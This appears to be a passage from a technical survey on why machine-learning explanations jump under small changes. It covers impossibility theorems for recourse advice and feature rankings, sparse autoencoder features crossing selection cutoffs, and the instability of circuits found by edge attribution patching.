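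The simplest example is f(x) = x², with a single feature. Suppose people want to raise the output by at least τ = 1 and can move by up to δ = 2. A person at x who moves left gains the most by moving the full distance, which changes the output by (x − 2)² − x² = 4 − 4x. This is at least 1 when x is at most 0.75. By symmetry, moving right works when x is at least −0.75.

| Position of the person | Directions that work | Sign of the arrow |
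|---|---|---|
| Below −0.75 | Left | Negative |
| From −0.75 to 0.75 | Left and right | Negative or positive |
| Above 0.75 | Right | Positive |

A continuous function that is negative at −1 and positive at 1 must equal zero somewhere between them. But an arrow of zero length gives no direction, and everyone on this line has a change that works, so the arrow must not be zero anywhere.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many randomly shifted copies of the input. Its explanations are always continuous, so they have to fail the other demand. For x², it returns 2x, which is zero at x = 0. A person there is given no direction to move, although moving in either direction would help.

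Fokkema and colleagues built a more realistic case after one of them struggled to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card. Their classifier accepts a portrait if the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background is large enough. This is x² again, where x is that difference. For one rejected photo, they tried gradient methods, LIME and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features with a formula from game theory. Each method gave every pixel the same value. These explanations don't help, because brightening or darkening the whole photo evenly doesn't change its contrast.

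For models with one feature, they also work out exactly when the conflict arises. Let L be the set of people who can succeed by moving left and R the set who can succeed by moving right, and suppose nobody succeeds by staying put. A continuous, recourse-sensitive method exists exactly when one can trim L and R so that they still cover the same people but neither contains a limit point of the other. For x², L and R together cover the whole line, but neither covers it alone. Since the line is connected, no trimming can separate them. The argument about subsets applies here too, because the choice between left and right is discrete even though the arrow itself is a number.

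### The nearest way out of a circle

Counterfactual explanations provide recourse, but they can be discontinuous. For example, the two-feature model f(x) = ‖x‖ − 1 rejects everyone inside the unit circle. For a rejected person at x ≠ 0, the nearest approved point is x/‖x‖, so the advice is to move directly away from the centre. A person at (0.01, 0) is sent to (1, 0), while a person at (−0.01, 0) is sent to (−1, 0). At the centre, every point on the circle is equally near, and no choice among them makes the advice continuous. The distance to the circle, 1 − ‖x‖, is still continuous everywhere inside it, as expected from Berge's theorem on optimal values.

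The nearest-point rule fails on the circle, but other rules may work. If δ is at least 2, everyone inside can get out by moving right, and an arrow that always points right is continuous. If δ is between 1 and 2, no continuous method works. A person close to the edge can't escape by crossing the whole disc, so the arrow there can't point straight at the centre. But Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that a continuous field of arrows on a disc either vanishes somewhere or points straight at the centre from some point on the edge. On a disc just inside the circle, a working method can do neither.

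Fokkema and colleagues also prove that nearest-point advice is both recourse sensitive and continuous if the approved region is closed and convex, as it is for a linear model, because each person then has exactly one nearest approved point. For more general goals, such as doubling one's current score, the set U(x) of good enough inputs changes with x. They use Berge's theorem to show that if U(x) is closed and both upper and lower hemicontinuous, nearest-point advice is still recourse sensitive, and it is continuous among the inputs that have only one nearest point. In the circle example, the advice is continuous once the centre is left out. But these conditions exclude most models in use, and adding one squared feature to a linear model can again give some inputs more than one nearest point.

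A jump affects people near a tie as well as those exactly on it, so it can matter even though ties are rare. When the approved region is closed and doesn't depend on x, the inputs with several nearest points form a set of measure zero, so a person drawn at random from a continuous distribution is almost never at a tie. Suppose a lender approves values below −1 and above 1, and the rejected applicants are spread evenly in between. The only tie is at 0, but everyone within 0.1 of it, a tenth of the rejected applicants, could find someone less than 0.1 away who gets the opposite advice. If the gap between the approved regions were only 0.2 wide, this would be true of everyone in it. Fokkema and colleagues also note that in extreme cases every user may be close to a discontinuity.

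### Rankings that have to survive retraining

A second impossibility theorem concerns changes to the model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study methods that rank features by their overall importance to a model. They start from the Rashomon effect, a term from the statistician Leo Breiman. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines it as the existence of several models that predict about equally well but compute different functions.

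The **Rashomon property** is more specific. Write φ_j(f) for the importance of feature j in model f. A class of models has the property if, for any two features j and k in the same correlated group, it contains models f and f′ with

φ_j(f) > φ_k(f) and φ_k(f′) > φ_j(f′).

The interesting case is when f and f′ are almost equally good, but the proof only needs the opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues place three demands on a ranking:

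- It is **faithful** to a model f if it puts j above k whenever φ_j(f) > φ_k(f).
- It is **stable** if it is the same for every model.
- It is **complete** if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

If a class of models has the Rashomon property, no ranking can be faithful, complete and stable. Suppose one were. Since it is complete, it puts one of the two features above the other, say j above k. Since it is stable, it must also put j above k for f′. But f′ gives k the higher score, so a faithful ranking must put k above j, which is a contradiction.

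An earlier paper, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), uses "complete" in a different sense. For SHAP, it means that the scores of all the features add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. The paper proves that methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP, can fail to improve on random guessing about a model's behaviour. Neither theorem implies the other.

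The proof by Caraker and colleagues is short because their definition of stability is strong. Under it, a stable ranking can't depend on the model at all, and they acknowledge in an appendix that such a ranking obviously can't agree with models that disagree with each other. The more important question is whether real training produces models that disagree in this way.

They argue that it does when two features, j and k, are interchangeable. Suppose the data look the same after j and k swap places, and the model class contains a swapped version of every model. Swapping the features in a model then gives an equally accurate model with the two importances exchanged. A training procedure that treats both features alike should rank each first half the time.

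The paper's abstract applies the theorem to collinear features in general, but its experiments show that the features must also be about equally important for their order to be unstable. The experiments used 50 gradient-boosted models trained on a breast cancer dataset. Two measurements of tumour cells, worst perimeter and worst area, have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped 48% of the time. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but differ in importance, and their order flipped only 2% of the time. In data from the lender Lending Club, some features had correlations as high as 0.86, yet no pair was unstable.

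Gradient boosting is especially prone to such reversals. It builds small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. When an early tree happens to use one feature from a correlated group, that feature absorbs the signal the group shares, and the others have less to contribute. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) gives evidence that this process concentrates SHAP scores on an arbitrary member of the group.

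Caraker and colleagues sort the possible methods into two families. Methods that explain a single model can be faithful and complete, but their ranking of interchangeable features changes with the seed. Methods that average scores across many retrained models are stable but report interchangeable features as tied.

Their claim that nothing lies outside these families needs qualifying. They exclude methods that return probabilities, intervals or sets. Alphabetical order is also a counterexample. It is perfectly stable, which their bound shows no method in the single-model family can be, and it has no ties, so it doesn't belong to the ensemble family either. The ranking is useless and disagrees with half the models about any interchangeable pair, but it shows that a method can keep stability and completeness by giving up faithfulness.

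### What the computer checked

Caraker and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their code contains 305 theorems and lemmas and 16 axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. The central impossibility theorem uses none of these axioms. It takes the Rashomon property as its hypothesis, so the check establishes that the conclusion follows from the property. Whether a particular collection of models has the property is an empirical question.

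The statements about how severe the problem is assume more. For gradient boosting, they derive that the feature chosen first receives

1/(1 − ρ²)

times the importance of its partner, where ρ is the correlation between the two. This formula rests on nine of the axioms, which include formulas for how often the trees split on each feature and the assumption that importance is proportional to the number of splits. At ρ = 0.9 it predicts a ratio of 5.26. In their simulations, the ratio of split counts was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees of depth three. A corrected formula with a fitted constant matches the single-split trees much better, and they advise readers to treat all such bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions. Their convergence result for ensemble averaging needs the full set of axioms.

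### How often rankings reverse in 77 datasets

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how common the problem is. On each, they trained 20 models with XGBoost, a gradient boosting program, and changed only the seed, which determines the random 80% of the rows and columns used for each tree. They ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value and examined every pair with a correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority.

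| Number of features | Datasets | Unstable datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 34 | 12 (35%) |
| 20 to 99 | 29 | 27 (93%) |
| 100 or more | 14 | 13 (93%) |
| Total | 77 | 52 (68%) |

The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from 56% to 77%. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models often miss an unstable pair. At least three of the 20 have to dissent before a pair counts. If the true rate of dissent is 10%, the chance of seeing three or more is only 32%. It rises to 60% for a true rate of 15% and 79% for a true rate of 20%. (The paper gives the survey's power at the 10% threshold as 32% in some places and about 60% in others. The lower figure is correct.)

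But the survey can also overcount unstable datasets. A pair with a true rate of 5%, well below the threshold, still has a 7.5% chance of producing three dissenters, which is enough for the whole dataset to count as unstable. With 20 such pairs, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 79% if the pairs were independent. Datasets with many features tend to have many correlated pairs, so false alarms may account for part of the 93%. Because of these false alarms, 68% is not a lower bound, but the survey is still good evidence that new seeds often reverse some pair of features in gradient-boosted models.

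Even one reversal can matter to the person who gets the explanation. In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and five correlated income features, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models and identified the main reason for each refusal under each model. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason depended on which model they used.

### From new seeds to neighbouring checkpoints

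Neither theorem limits how much an explanation changes between consecutive checkpoints. Fokkema and colleagues keep the model fixed and vary the input. Caraker and colleagues keep the features fixed and compare models from separate training runs.

The recourse argument also applies to a changing model. If the person stays at 0 and the model is f_θ(y) = (y − θ)², then moving θ from 1 to −1 has the same effect as moving the person from −1 to 1 under the original x², because only the person's position relative to θ matters. The advice must switch from left to right along the way, and no recourse-sensitive method can make that switch continuously in θ.

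We know from this that a reversal must happen, but not when. If training takes a hundred small steps from θ = 1 to θ = −1, the advice must reverse during at least one step but may barely change during the other 99. If training moves θ from 1 to 2, the advice doesn't have to reverse.

For rankings, we can apply the second theorem to a class that contains only two checkpoints. One complete ranking can then be faithful to both unless they put some pair of features in opposite orders. The lender's checkpoints A and B put recent credit applications and length of employment in opposite orders and agree on the other nine pairs, so no single ranking can be faithful to both. We can't predict from the theorem whether an update will reverse a pair, but the gap and the drift give more information about that.

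The 50% flip rate for interchangeable features also doesn't apply to successive checkpoints. Training from a new seed sets the order of these features from scratch, but a feature that is well ahead at one checkpoint will probably still be ahead at the next.

In a small experiment, Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, from five seeds and ranked the words in test sentences by how much attention the model paid them. The order was unstable for 14.5% of the pairs of neighbouring words. When they instead added random noise to the original model's attention weights, the figure was 88%. They attribute the difference to the size of the changes, which were on the order of 0.001 for fine-tuning and 0.02 for the noise. All these models started from the same parameters, so they resemble checkpoints more than models trained from scratch do. But the experiment compares separate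 fine-tuning runs, not successive points in one run, and Caraker and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

### What each way out gives up

A method can avoid these theorems by dropping one of the requirements that cause the contradiction. Each way of doing this has a drawback, and most still leave some smaller jumps.

| Way out | Demand it gives up | What can still change abruptly |
|---|---|---|
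| Report every answer that works | A single answer | An option appears or disappears |
| Report similar features as tied | A complete ranking | A pair goes from ranked to tied |
| Average over retrained models | Faithfulness to one model | Two features with similar averages swap places |
| Use one fixed ranking for all models | Faithfulness to one model | Nothing |

**Allowing more than one answer** works well in the x² example. A method could report "left" below −0.75, "right" above 0.75, and both in between. The set of options still changes abruptly at ±0.75, so it is upper but not lower hemicontinuous. However, any two people no more than 1.5 apart share at least one option, so they never receive completely opposite advice. Fokkema and colleagues suggest sets of this kind as a way around their theorem.

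**Giving up a complete ranking** has a similar effect. "j above k", "tied" and "k above j" are still three discrete answers, so the connectedness argument applies and the report must jump if it changes. But when an update slightly changes two nearly equal scores, the report can now switch between a ranking and a tie instead of reversing the order. A method can also certify only the top of the ranking and leave most of the rest undecided. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* develops tests for whether the K highest-ranked features are correct with high probability. These tests account only for the random sampling inside an attribution method, so a certified ranking may still change when the model does.

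Giving up faithfulness to one model can make sense for a scientist who wants to know which features matter in a dataset, since the order of interchangeable features in any one model is an arbitrary result of training. It suits an auditor less well, because the auditor wants to know about checkpoints A and B, while an average over retrained models describes what the training procedure tends to produce. If an update made the deployed model rely on length of employment instead of recent credit applications, the average could hide the change the auditor was looking for.

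## How often do sparse autoencoder features cross the selection cutoff?

The impossibility theorems show that jumps must happen somewhere, but not how often. Sparse autoencoders are a good place to count them because an SAE makes a new selection at every position in a text. In studies so far, features cross the cutoff often. Removing a single feature from a small language model changed the next layer's selection in 74% to 89% of cases, and rewording a text made many of the rarer features drop out. But a crossing can leave the model's own computation almost unchanged. These results also come from edited activations and reworded texts, not from successive checkpoints.

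### Three selection rules

A TopK SAE scores every feature, keeps any positive scores among the k largest as weights, and rebuilds the activation from them. The rebuilt activation is never exact, and the part it misses is the reconstruction residual.

ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs differ from TopK SAEs in how they select. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive all three rules from one small optimization problem. Given a feature's score u, the problem is to choose a weight z of at least zero that minimises ½(z − u)² plus a penalty. The penalty determines the rule:

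- **ReLU:** the penalty is λz, so it grows with the weight. The best weight is u − λ, or zero if that is negative. As λ shrinks to zero, this becomes the plain ReLU rule.
- **JumpReLU:** the penalty is a fixed charge λ for any non-zero weight. Keeping the feature costs λ and dropping it costs ½u², so it is worth keeping when u is above √(2λ). In practice, JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature.
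- **TopK:** there is no charge, but at most k features may have non-zero weights. Since dropping a feature with a positive score u costs ½u², the cheapest choice is to keep the k largest.

If λ = 0.08, the JumpReLU threshold is 0.4. At a score of exactly 0.4, weights of 0 and 0.4 both give the minimum loss of 0.08, so the best weight jumps between them as the score crosses the threshold. Under the ReLU penalty, there is always a single best weight, and it changes continuously with the score.

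Weights in a TopK SAE usually jump too, from zero to about the cutoff. But if fewer than k scores are positive, the effective cutoff is zero and features enter as gradually as in a ReLU SAE.

### Removing one feature at a time

Li measured crossings in five public pairs of TopK SAEs, with the SAEs in each pair trained on consecutive layers of a Pythia model. Each SAE has 32,768 features and selects 16 or 32 of them per position. At each of 512 positions in held-out text, Li reduced the weight of each selected feature at the earlier layer, one at a time, ran the model's next layer on the altered activation, and checked which features the second SAE selected. Li also did this for a pair of ReLU SAEs. The table shows how often the selection changed, calculated from Li's counts.

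| SAE pair | Weight set to zero | Weight halved | Weight cut by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2 | 74% | 56% | 19% |
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 84% | 65% | 22% |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4 and 5 | 89% | 71% | 24% |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 89% | 70% | 24% |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4 | 88% | 69% | 25% |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4, ReLU | 69% | 53% | 21% |

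Most of these changes were small. When an intervention changed the selection for Pythia-70M at layers 3 and 4, it replaced about two of the 16 features on average, leaving a Jaccard overlap of roughly 0.8.

Crossings are common because some feature is nearly always just below the cutoff. In the TopK pairs, the highest unselected score was typically 0.008 to 0.018 below the cutoff. The cutoff was 6% to 15% of the largest score at the same position. When a feature crossed the cutoff, its weight typically changed 6 to 10 times as much as its score.

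The ReLU pair's selected set changed almost as often as the other pairs' sets, so comparing feature names would make it look nearly as unstable. But the crossing features accounted for only about 5% of the squared change in its weights, far less than in the TopK pairs. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two types of SAE also differ in their training and software, and the ReLU SAE had about 87 active features at each position.

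Even rounding errors can move a feature across the cutoff. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a small TopK SAE on synthetic data with the same code on Linux and Windows, where the compiled software rounds the last digit differently. Of the features that the SAE had apparently recovered, three never became active in the Linux version and four never became active in the Windows version. One feature was so close to the cutoff that rounding determined whether it ever became active, although the continuous measurements agreed to four decimal places. This SAE was deliberately poor, and the counts for a better one were the same on both systems.

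### Attribution graphs and the old selection

An attribution graph lets researchers estimate what a feature does without rerunning the model for every possible change. Each edge is a derivative, the rate at which one score at the next layer changes with one feature's weight at the earlier layer. Multiplying these derivatives by the change in that feature's weight predicts a change Δ in the next layer's scores.

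The usual method then adds these changes only to the features that were already selected. With p for the old scores, z for the old weights, and P for the operation that keeps the old selected features and sets the rest to zero, the predicted weights are

ẑ = z + PΔ.

Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the changes to every score and selects again:

ẑ = TopK(p + Δ).

In the three-feature example, the scores of a, b and c are 0.60, 0.41 and 0.40, and the method keeps the two highest. Suppose an intervention lowers b by 0.02 and raises c by 0.02. The weight of b falls from 0.41 to 0, and the weight of c rises from 0 to 0.42. The usual graph predicts a fall of 0.02 for b and no change for c, even though its derivatives are exactly right. Li divides the size of the prediction error by the size of the true change, so predicting no change scores 1. Here the usual graph scores 0.98 and the margin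 graph scores 0.

On the Pythia-70M pair at layers 3 and 4, the median error after zeroing one feature was 0.739 for the usual graph and 0.121 for the margin graph. Most of the usual graph's error comes from the cutoff. Features that enter the selection carry about a third of the squared change, and the usual graph predicts no change for them, so its error would be around √(1/3), or 0.58, even if its other predictions were exact. It also misses most of the drop in the features that leave the selection. The margin graph's remaining error comes from curvature, because derivatives are exact only for very small changes.

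The cutoff moves as well as the scores, so comparing each new score with the old cutoff works poorly. With the three sizes of intervention pooled, that method had an error of 0.516, against 0.033 for the margin graph. Li also tried to predict which features would enter, given how many did. Choosing the features closest to the cutoff was right 43% of the time. Choosing those with the largest predicted increase was right less than 3% of the time, since a feature far below the cutoff can gain a lot and still not enter. Combining the two was right 85% of the time.

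The advantage of selecting again depends on the size of the change. When Li cut a weight by a tenth, the median errors were 0.017 and 0.010, because most of these interventions crossed no cutoff. When Li removed all 16 features at once, the derivatives became unreliable and the margin graph did slightly worse than the usual one (0.670 against 0.631). Anyone who can run the model can avoid the problem by recomputing the weights exactly, which was also faster than the margin graph in Li's GPU tests.

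### Why better weights predicted the output worse

The margin graph predicts the SAE's weights much better, so it should also predict the model's behaviour better. Li tested this on subject-verb agreement with prompts such as "The author near the cabinets", after which the model should prefer "is" to "are". Li measured the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verbs. For each intervention, Li replaced the SAE's weights inside the model with predicted ones, kept the reconstruction residual from before the intervention, and compared the resulting change in this difference with the true change.

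| Weights written into the model | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Predicted with the old selection | 0.146 |
| The same, plus randomly chosen new features | 0.185 |
| Old weights, unchanged | 0.237 |
| Exact new weights | 0.269 |
| Predicted by selecting again | 0.285 |

The margin graph came last, worse even than assuming that nothing changes. Predicting the weights better wouldn't have helped much, because using the exact weights did almost as badly. The error comes from the residual that Li left unchanged.

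An activation is the sum of the rebuilt activation and the residual. When a feature crosses the cutoff, the rebuilt activation jumps because one feature's direction disappears and another's appears, each with a weight near the cutoff. The language model never applies the SAE's selection rule, so its own activation doesn't jump, and the residual must jump by the same amount in the opposite direction. In Li's TopK pairs, the features that crossed the cutoff produced a change typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the activation, and the residual cancelled the excess. Writing the new weights into the model without the new residual adds a jump that was absent from the model's original activations.

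The list of active features can therefore show one concept replaced by another when the model has moved only slightly, between two states that the SAE describes with different features. A large change in the model also moves features across the cutoff, so a crossing alone doesn't show whether the model changed a little or a lot.

The output test covers one small model, one pair of SAEs and one task. Li had planned a second task, continuing a repeated sequence of words, but Pythia-70M got only 44% of the trial prompts right, too few to include the task. The ranking in the table might depend on the task, though the argument about the residual doesn't.

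### Retraining the SAE on the same model

The cutoff also causes trouble when researchers compare attribution graphs from two separately trained SAEs. Li trained six pairs of SAEs on activations from the same Pythia-70M model, changing the random seed each time. The experiment therefore varies the SAEs while the language model stays fixed.

Two SAEs trained this way have different features, but combinations of those features may describe the same directions. Li therefore wrote each feature vector of one SAE as a weighted sum of up to 32 feature vectors from the other and used these sums to translate the second SAE's graph into the first SAE's features. The score is the share of the first graph's squared size that the translation reproduces. On the whole graph, including unselected features, the score was 0.57, compared with 0.22 when Li paired features one to one.

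For the features that the first SAE selected, the translation reproduced 0.85 of the graph when it could use every feature of the second SAE, and 0.47 when it was limited to the features that the second SAE selected. Even for two SAEs that started from the same initial values and were trained on the same data in a different order, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.51. Much of the apparent difference between these SAEs is therefore a difference in which features they select.

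Li attributes the loss to features just below the cutoff. Adding back the tenth of unselected features nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%. But a tenth is about 1,600 features, and each SAE selects only 32, so selecting slightly more features might not recover much.

When researchers train a new SAE at every checkpoint and then match features between checkpoints, as *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) does, some of the differences they find would appear even if the language model had not changed.

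### Paraphrases and the size of k

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed the input instead. They asked GPT-4o to paraphrase short texts, checked by hand that the meaning was the same, and passed both versions through GPT-2. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on the paraphrase, given that it is active on the original text. They focus mainly on rare features, which are active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, because researchers often train larger SAEs to find them.

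In Huang and colleagues' first comparison, the larger SAE was less reliable. An SAE with 3,072 features that kept 32 of them had a rare-feature sensitivity of 0.650, while one with 12,288 features that kept 128 had 0.585. Sensitivity for common features, those active on at least half of activations, was above 0.95 in both. To find out whether the number of features (the width) or the number kept (k) was responsible, they trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of k, using three seeds for each.

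| Features kept (k) | Rare-feature sensitivity | Texts with a gap below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Width made almost no difference, with averages of 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 from the narrowest to the widest. Raising k lowered sensitivity even though it improved reconstruction. This is probably because the highest scores are spread out and the lower ones are crowded together, so the gaps between scores are smaller at a cutoff of rank 128 than at rank 32. Each swap changes the overlap less in a longer list, but swaps are also more likely.

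The 54% figure probably overstates the danger. Huang and colleagues note that when k is large, the kth score is often negative, and a TopK SAE sets negative scores to zero. A narrow gap between two negative scores therefore can't change any weight. Some features also drop out because their scores fall below zero, without other features outranking them. Under a small change, such a feature loses its weight gradually.

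A feature's margin, its distance above the cutoff, predicted whether it would drop out. Huang and colleagues sorted 37,756 selected features by margin and divided them into eight equal groups. After paraphrasing, 94% of the group nearest the cutoff had dropped out, compared with 0.6% of the group farthest from it. Overall, about half dropped out. The rate for features that were really active is probably lower, because the total is almost exactly 128 features for each of 295 text pairs and so seems to include features with negative scores.

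Another test compared a random feature that dropped out with a random feature that survived. The one that dropped out had the smaller margin 73% of the time at the layer studied most, and 75% to 85% of the time at six others. The eight groups would imply about 90%, so the two results can't come from the same set of features.

The same pattern appeared in a public JumpReLU SAE for a larger model, Gemma-2-9B. About 24% of features dropped out overall, including 62% of those nearest their thresholds and 1.5% of those farthest away. Features can therefore cross a threshold often even when the SAE doesn't limit how many can be active at once.

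Several details limit what we can conclude from these rates. The experiments averaged the activations over all the words in a text before applying the SAE, although the SAE was trained on activations at single positions. Some rare features may represent a particular word or sentence structure, and those should drop out when the wording changes. The paper also reports a sensitivity of 0.585 in one table and 0.454 in another for what appears to be the same group of SAEs, so the trend with k is more trustworthy than the exact levels. Paraphrasing is also only one way to change an input. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), adding context or a wrapper around a prompt changed the active features more than small local edits did.

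### Training features to keep their rank

Huang and colleagues used the margin result to design a new training objective, which they call pairwise rank stabilization. For every feature i that is active on a text, the SAE pays a penalty if the feature's score on the paraphrase, a_i, isn't clearly above its nearest rivals:

penalty = λ × max(0, γ − (a_i − B)).

Here B is a smooth average of the eight scores just below the cutoff on the paraphrase, γ is the required lead of 0.01, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The objective is meant to keep the same features above the cutoff, not to widen the gap in general.

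| Training objective | Rare-feature sensitivity | Reconstruction error | Features that are ever active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.585 | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| Match the active sets of paraphrases | 0.655 | 0.886 | 96.6% |
| Widen the gap at the cutoff | 0.428 | 3.584 | 73.2% |
| Rank stabilization | 0.707 | 0.888 | 96.7% |

Widening the gap halved the share of texts with a narrow gap, but it also quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare features less reliable. Rank stabilization left the share of narrow gaps unchanged. Huang and colleagues had used these texts to choose their settings, so they repeated the test on 856 new texts, where sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555.

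Part of this gain may come from features becoming easier to activate. In a related test, the share of rare features that stayed active on the correct paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755, but the share active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text also rose, from 0.452 to 0.507. The difference between the two, which measures how well the features track meaning, grew by only 0.01. The objective also had little effect on other models, with a gain of 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and a loss of 0.8 points on Gemma-2-9B.

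### Crossings during fine-tuning

Li edited activations inside a fixed language model and retrained SAEs on it, and Huang and colleagues changed the text. Neither changed the model's parameters, so the rates they report aren't rates per model update. An update could cause far fewer crossings or far more.

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, separately on four tasks and applied the same public JumpReLU SAEs throughout. On three of the tasks, Chopra compared the model with its original version after every 400 training examples, using 100 held-out texts. The comparison used cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The table shows the results at layer 22 of 26 for training on MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

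| Training examples | Similarity of activations | Similarity of SAE weights |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.971 | 0.740 |
| 800 | 0.966 | 0.678 |
| 1,200 | 0.963 | 0.637 |
| 1,600 | 0.962 | 0.602 |
| 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

The SAE enlarged a change in the activations that was already substantial, although Chopra concludes that the activations look stable while the features underneath diverge greatly. The activations had a cosine similarity of 0.960. If two vectors have the same length and a similarity of c, the difference between them is √(2(1 − c)) times that length. By this measure, the activations had changed by about 28% and the SAE weights by about 94%. The SAE weights changed less in other cases, with a similarity of 0.874 at layer 7 after the same training and 0.707 at layer 22 after training to refuse harmful requests.

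The table doesn't show how much of the enlargement came from features crossing their thresholds. When a JumpReLU feature switches on, its weight is at least as large as its threshold, so crossings could account for much of the enlargement, but features that stayed active may also have changed a lot. Chopra studied features switching on or off by nudging the original model's activations along the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved them. These crossings were simulated, so they don't tell us how many occurred between real checkpoints. Every comparison was with the original model, so we also can't tell how many features changed between 1,600 and 2,000 examples.

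Keeping the SAE fixed avoids the differences that retraining introduces, but the SAE may fit the model less well as training moves the model away from the version the SAE was trained on. The problem is bigger over a whole pretraining run than over a short fine-tuning run. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), an SAE that described the output matrix of the final Pythia-160M checkpoint failed on early checkpoints.

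Li divides the change in weights between features that cross the cutoff and features that stay selected. The same method would work on two neighbouring fine-tuning checkpoints, with the same SAE and the same texts. If most of the change came from features that had been close to their thresholds, Chopra's drop from 0.960 to 0.557 would be largely a product of the selection rule. If features far from their thresholds had crossed too, fine-tuning would have changed the model's representations by much more than it takes to move a nearby feature across the cutoff.

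## How much of a circuit survives a small change?

Researchers have also traced circuits across checkpoints, and the selected components often change even between checkpoints that perform a task equally well. But circuits also change for a single model when the sample of prompts differs.

### From interventions to a list of edges

Circuit discovery usually starts from pairs of prompts. In indirect object identification (IOI), the clean prompt might be "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt ends in "Mary gave a drink to", so "John" becomes the right answer. The researcher measures how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John" and looks for the edges that produce this preference, in four steps:

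1. **Intervene.** Run the model on the clean prompt, but make one edge carry the value it has on the corrupted prompt. The change in the preference is the edge's score for this pair.
2. **Approximate.** Exact scores need extra runs for every edge and every pair, and GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead multiplies the change in an edge's value by the gradient of the preference, which takes only three passes through the model for all the edges together. EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt.
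3. **Average.** Take the mean of each edge's scores over all the pairs.
4. **Select.** Keep the edges with the largest absolute scores.

Researchers can fix the number of edges in advance or use a test to choose it. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) look for the smallest number of top-ranked edges that preserves 80% of the model's performance. After selecting edges, the pipeline in *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) removes any nodes left disconnected from the rest of the graph.

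In the fourth step, small differences in the scores can change the circuit's structure by moving an edge across the cutoff. The clean-up can enlarge this change. If a circuit contains a path from A to B to C and the edge from B to C drops out, B no longer leads anywhere, so the clean-up also removes the edge from A to B.

The edge scores used at this step are noisy. Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for GPT-2 Small and found that an edge's score often varied between prompts by about half its average. With EAP, the variation often exceeded the average. Suppose two edges have true average scores of 1.00 and 0.95, and their scores vary independently between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. In a sample of 100 prompts, the weaker edge will have the higher average 36% of the time.

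### One hundred resampled datasets

To see how this noise affects whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on three models and three tasks, which were IOI, subject-verb agreement, and Greater-Than (completing a date with a later year). They created 100 bootstrap datasets by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so some prompts repeated and others were left out. In separate tests, they generated new datasets of the same kind or paraphrased the prompts. The table shows the average Jaccard overlap between the resulting edge sets for the eight model-task combinations with results.

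| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
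| Agreement, GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |

Of the three changes to the data, bootstrap resampling altered the circuits most. Across the five combinations that went through all three tests, the average overlap was 0.43 for bootstrap datasets, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. Two circuits of the same size with an overlap of 0.43 share about 60% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under bootstrap resampling is at least 0.8. Only GPT-2 Small on subject-verb agreement reaches that threshold, and its circuit has a single edge.

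But the comparison between bootstrap and new datasets isn't entirely fair. Méloux and colleagues also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on IOI, the error was 0.69 with bootstrap datasets and 0.22 with new ones. Resampling can't explain the difference, because the circuit from the original dataset also had an error of 0.69. The new datasets must differ from the original in some other way, which may also have made their circuits more stable.

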